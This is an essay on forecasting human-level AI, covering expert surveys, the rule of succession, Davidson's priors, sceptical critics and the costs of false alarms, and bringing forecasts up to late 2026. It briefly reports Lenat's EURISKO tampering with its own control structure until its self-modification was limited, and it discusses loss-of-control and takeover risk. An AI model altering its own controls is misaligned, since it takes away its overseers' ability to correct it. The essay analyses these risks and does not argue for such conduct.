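The wording of a question can matter more than either shift. The first survey in Grace's series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included some questions about HLMI directly and others about when machines could do every human occupation. The answers ought to be similar, but in the 2023 survey the 50% date for automating all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. The results also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gives just three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst has to judge how to fit a curve through them and how to merge everyone's curves.

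The 2050 date from 2026 is a forecast of when most of the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The date also assumes that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, a rough calculation from the panel's other answers puts the 50% date in the late 2050s. Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median national-security practitioner's best guess was 2032.

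### Forecasts that were too slow

Nearly all the famous failed forecasts in AI were of machines that arrived late or never, but Bostrom's chapter contains a small error in the other direction. He noted that programs for the board game Go had been improving by about one grade a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, less than two years after the book came out, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Progress was faster than the trend because AlphaGo combined neural networks and search in a new way.

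Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress through "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can estimate the timing of the first fairly well. As an example of the second, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved. They suggested only that its age hinted that a solution was probably not close. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI 14 years later, in November 2026.

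This supports their main point that forecasts about insights need very wide margins. But it weakens the one clue they thought they had, which was a problem's age. Age is evidence of how hard people find a problem, so it becomes less useful once something other than people is working on it.

In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with a prize of $1 million each. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a survey question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on that level. Their median answer was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, had himself given only a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027.

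Todd reviewed other forecasts from the previous 18 months and found the same error in most of them. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate.

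The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a very clear case because the forecast and the result came only weeks apart. Experts forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

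Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different set of forecasts and found the median about right on tests of AI research skills. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Progress on tests can exceed expectations for years without showing how long machines will take to do every job, which is what respondents to the long-range surveys estimate. And 18 months of underestimates is a short record compared with several decades of mostly overestimates.

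### The spread of views at the end of 2026

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, has needed revision in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the *AI 2027* group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

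On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

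That is a large change of mind to base mostly on one report. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the lower end the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other methods, including simple extrapolations of how much AI speeds up research, and most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the methods share much of the same recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

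The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After AI's results in mathematics, he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

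The 2027 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A company could automate AI research long before machines do all the work in the economy. The probabilities show the disagreement more clearly. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

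## What follows from the failed predictions for timelines and for risk

AI's failed forecasts are a good reason to stop giving narrow ranges of dates, and John McCarthy seems to have learned this from experience. According to a later book by Hans Moravec, which Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

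That is a reasonable response to having been wrong. As Bostrom noted, the error could lie in either direction, so some of the probability belongs on early dates. Critics who cite the failed forecasts often move all of it to late ones. A short calculation shows roughly how much of that shift the failed forecasts justify.

### How much decades of failure should count

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if someone knows only that it has risen on each of N days so far. His answer, the rule of succession, is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. For AI, each year of research is a trial that might have produced a human-level machine, and every trial so far has failed.

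Imaginary trials can also express an opinion that someone held before the research began. If they gave the first year a 1 in k chance, they add k imaginary years with one success among them. After n real years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n). The chance of failing again is (k + n − 1)/(k + n) next year, (k + n)/(k + n + 1) the year after, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together nearly everything cancels, so the chance of success within the next m years is

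m / (k − 1 + n + m).

In 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, n was 58. For the following 20 years the formula gives:

| Chance given to the first year | 20-year chance at the start, in 1956 | 20-year chance in 2014, after 58 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The failures force an extreme optimist to change their mind, but 58 years without success barely affects the view of a sceptic who expected to wait centuries. The formula's dates also span centuries. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success reaches 10% by about 2054 and 50% only in 2371.

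Bostrom observes that the expected date of human-level AI recedes by one year per year, but this does not by itself show that the forecasters were unreasonable. A reader's comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, however many have already failed, so a person who always says "20 more" is making no mistake. If the odds are unknown, the expected date should recede even faster, because each failure is also evidence that the odds are poor. The early optimists went wrong by giving human-level AI far too high a chance of arriving in any given year.

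### Davidson's version, and what it omits

Tom Davidson turned this calculation into a long report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how many people and how much computing power were going into AI, and on whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

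Laplace's original rule gives 20%, but Davidson rejected it because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Its estimates also depend on an arbitrary definition of a trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

He therefore took the outside view and estimated the first-year chance from the record of comparable projects. He looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and listed 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years. He also looked at technologies that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

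If each year counts as one trial, 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by the growth in research effort raises this to 8%, and by the growth in computing power to 15%. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many more trials. Davidson combined these versions, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low chance. Anyone whose figure is below about 5% must have reached it mainly by believing, before the research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

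The method unrealistically assumes the same chance of success in every trial. Davidson compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. More seriously, the method ignores how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

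The omission now has the opposite effect. At the end of 2026, assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives a 5.1% chance of success in the next 20 years, slightly less than in 2014. It counts the twelve years in between only as twelve more failures, even though they brought AlphaGo, ChatGPT and AI's proofs of famous conjectures. The formula is useful for measuring how much the history of failure should matter, but it is a poor way to forecast AI from 2026.

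The outside view also gives very different answers depending on which cases count as similar. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist compares the present AI boom with earlier ones, sees no difference from the outside, and puts human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. But there have been only two or three earlier booms. Davidson's 75-year median, counted from 1956, would point to 2031.

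### From missed dates to "never"

Some critics of Bostrom drew a much stronger conclusion from AI's history. Edward Geist, a nuclear-security researcher with a doctorate in history, reviewed *Superintelligence* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015). He wrote that AI's history suggests Bostrom's superintelligence is "a practical impossibility", although he saw no barrier to human-level AI.

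Geist's argument is better than a simple appeal to missed dates because it rests on why the early programs failed. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's General Problem Solver could in principle solve any fully specified symbolic problem, but most practical problems are not fully specified. In the 1970s researchers decided that a program's power came from its knowledge and that almost any method of inference would do. By the end of the 1980s they had found that answering a query could take exponential time in the worst case, even with simple languages for representing knowledge. Geist infers that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining how it reasons, and that adding knowledge would make its reasoning slower and slower.

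These limits apply to people too. Geist himself says that humans rely on fallible heuristics because exact solutions take too long. A machine with better heuristics could therefore far outperform people and still face the same worst cases, and the mathematics does not imply that machines must stop near human ability. Geist also observed that neural networks had yet to reason the way the best symbolic programs did. That was fair in 2015, but systems built on neural networks have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

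His best example of a symbolic program, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for finding new rules. Lenat entered it in a 1981 wargame tournament in which players designed fleets of warships, and its odd-looking fleet beat everyone. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a completely different strategy. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit because he had to weed out the program's many stupid ideas. He also had to stop it from damaging its own control structure, and eventually limited its ability to modify itself.

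Geist argues from this that a self-improving machine would probably not keep its original goals, which he calls a "showstopper" for Bostrom's plans to give such a machine friendly goals. If he is right, the control problem is harder than Bostrom thought, which counts against Bostrom's remedy but is hardly a reason to worry less.

In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He granted that true AI is logically possible but called it "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it. He concluded that people should not worry about it.

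Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replies to this kind of reasoning with two cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. Yudkowsky chose cases that suit his argument, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is decades or two years away, so it is poor evidence about the date.

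A milder argument is that today's forecasters have inherited the old optimism. Geist writes that Bostrom's idea of superintelligence builds on "similar discredited assumptions" to those of the pioneers. But only the first boom was mainly about human-level machines, and a single episode is weak evidence of a pattern. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seem to have discussed such machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious.

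Recent forecasts have also moved in both directions. In a podcast episode recorded in January, Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Later that year, people's timelines became longer than they had been before those models existed. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had again moved their forecasts much earlier.

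A sceptic can reasonably distrust forecasts that change this quickly, but after rejecting a date of 2027 still needs another estimate. It might come from Davidson's comparisons or from the expert surveys, neither of which supports an answer of "never".

### If the boom ends in a bust

Hanson's *This AI boom will also bust*, written when companies were first rushing to use deep learning, compares the economic value of AI with that of an innovation in pipes. An innovation that improves all pipes is worth a great deal, but one that improves only the very largest produces impressive demonstrations and little total gain, because most of the value is in small pipes. Hanson had heard from people in the business that most firms wanting advanced machine learning needed simple statistics on cleaned-up data instead. He concluded that the new methods could not remake the world economy in two decades,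 and that a boom built on the hope that they would "must soon bust".

Hanson's comparison fits AI less well now in one respect. He was writing about software that makes predictions from a company's data, but people now use a single chatbot for thousands of small jobs, which is much closer to improving every pipe. His economic forecast has held up better, since AI has not yet had a large effect on growth or employment. Neither point has much to do with danger, which Hanson doesn't discuss in the piece.

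Others still expect a crash. DeLong (2026), in *Digital Gods, Cardboard Brains, & the Coming AI Bust*, predicts a "spectacular" financial correction because he thinks the AI companies have unsustainable business models and depend on money circulating among themselves and their chip suppliers. That may well happen, but Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, expects AI to transform the economy even though he thinks it is in a bubble and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money" (London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, *AI's double bubble trouble*).

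A bust could still delay advanced AI. The higher figures in Davidson's report depend on rapid growth in researchers and computing power, so a crash that stopped this growth would be a reason to expect advanced AI later, perhaps by years. But research can continue through a crash, as it did in the second AI winter, so a crash would not justify dropping the subject.

### Waiting for a clearer sign

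A more practical objection is that nobody needs to work on the dangers of advanced AI until it is closer. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes a moderate version of this argument. It advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks for now, but accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human level.

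This is sensible if people can tell when to switch, but Yudkowsky argues that they won't be able to. His essay begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm overcomes this hesitation, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

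Yudkowsky thinks AI will produce many warning signs but no clear signal that AGI is near, since experts can explain away any single achievement by saying that the task was easier than it looked. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. The best systems at the time scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%.

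The anecdote is about one panel, and the prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote. His broader claim has held up well so far. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and informed people still disagree about whether it will automate research in 2027 or all work around 2040. But the essay is weaker as an argument for any particular action. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people would start thinking today about aliens due to land in thirty years, but in that example everyone knows that the aliens are coming.

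### Failed forecasts of danger

The famous failed predictions in AI's history were about what machines would be able to do. Warnings about advanced AI are usually conditional claims that people may lose control of it if they build it. A missed date doesn't test those claims.

There were also few early warnings of catastrophe that could have proved wrong. Bostrom complains that most of the pioneers gave no thought to the consequences of success, though this is slightly unfair to Simon. In a 1957 speech that Geist quotes, Simon said that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstripped their "intellectual power and speed", but he did not warn of catastrophe. I. J. Good came closer to a warning in the 1960s. In the passage that introduced the intelligence explosion, which Floridi reproduces, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people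 need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

History gives little reason to think the danger is unreal and no evidence that it is real. It affects the risk estimate mainly by changing how likely the machines are to arrive. If that chance is 5.3% over 20 years, as in the table, and we assume for illustration that such machines would have a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is about 1 in 190. That is about 42 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A sceptic who halves the chance of arrival still gets 21 million expected deaths, which is a reason to spend less on prevention but not to spend nothing.

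This sort of multiplication can be abused, because a large enough disaster makes even a tiny probability look urgent. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, admits that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning stops being sound. The reasoning also assumes that the spending would reduce the risk.

### The cost of false alarms

Critics often compare the fear of AI to earlier scares. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as the latest in a long run of panics and says all the earlier ones were mistaken. Its examples include a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people.

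In 2024 Alexander criticized an especially weak version of this argument, which holds that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. A list of false scares is useful only if someone has shown that false scares are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. Even the coffee example is doubtful, because people feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he says they did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

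Alexander then applies the same test to his own side. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had found this persuasive, but he concedes that it has the same form as the coffee argument. Yudkowsky's stories about Wright and Fermi have the same weakness. An example that someone went looking for shows only that such things sometimes happen. Nobody would be left to record a correct warning of human extinction, so the failure of every such warning so far is less reassuring than it sounds.

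The critics' argument that false alarms do harm is stronger than their list of past scares. Geist thought that money for Bostrom's research programme would do more good if it were spent on existing threats such as nuclear war, which ordinary AI could make worse. His example was submarine-hunting drones, which could upset the balance between nuclear powers without being at all intelligent. False alarms also make a forecaster less credible. By the rule of succession, a listener who at first gives a forecaster's warnings an even chance of being right should give the next one only a 1 in 12 chance after ten false alarms. This applies to repeated warnings about AI from the same people, since warnings about subjects such as famine have little bearing on AI.

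How much a failed prediction matters depends on what people are expected to do in response. Yudkowsky cannot remember a single fire alarm that turned out to involve a fire, yet people still leave buildings when one sounds because it takes only a few minutes. Society can likewise fund some research on how to control advanced AI at little expense. Halting AI development would be expensive, and a government that did so because of a mistaken forecast would find it much harder to get support a second time.

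The critics' case is therefore strongest against warnings that major sacrifices are needed by a particular year. Forecasters can avoid some of the damage by giving a range and saying what evidence would change it, as the better ones already do. But a range as wide as McCarthy's "five to 500 years", though almost impossible to get wrong, gives nobody much reason to act now.
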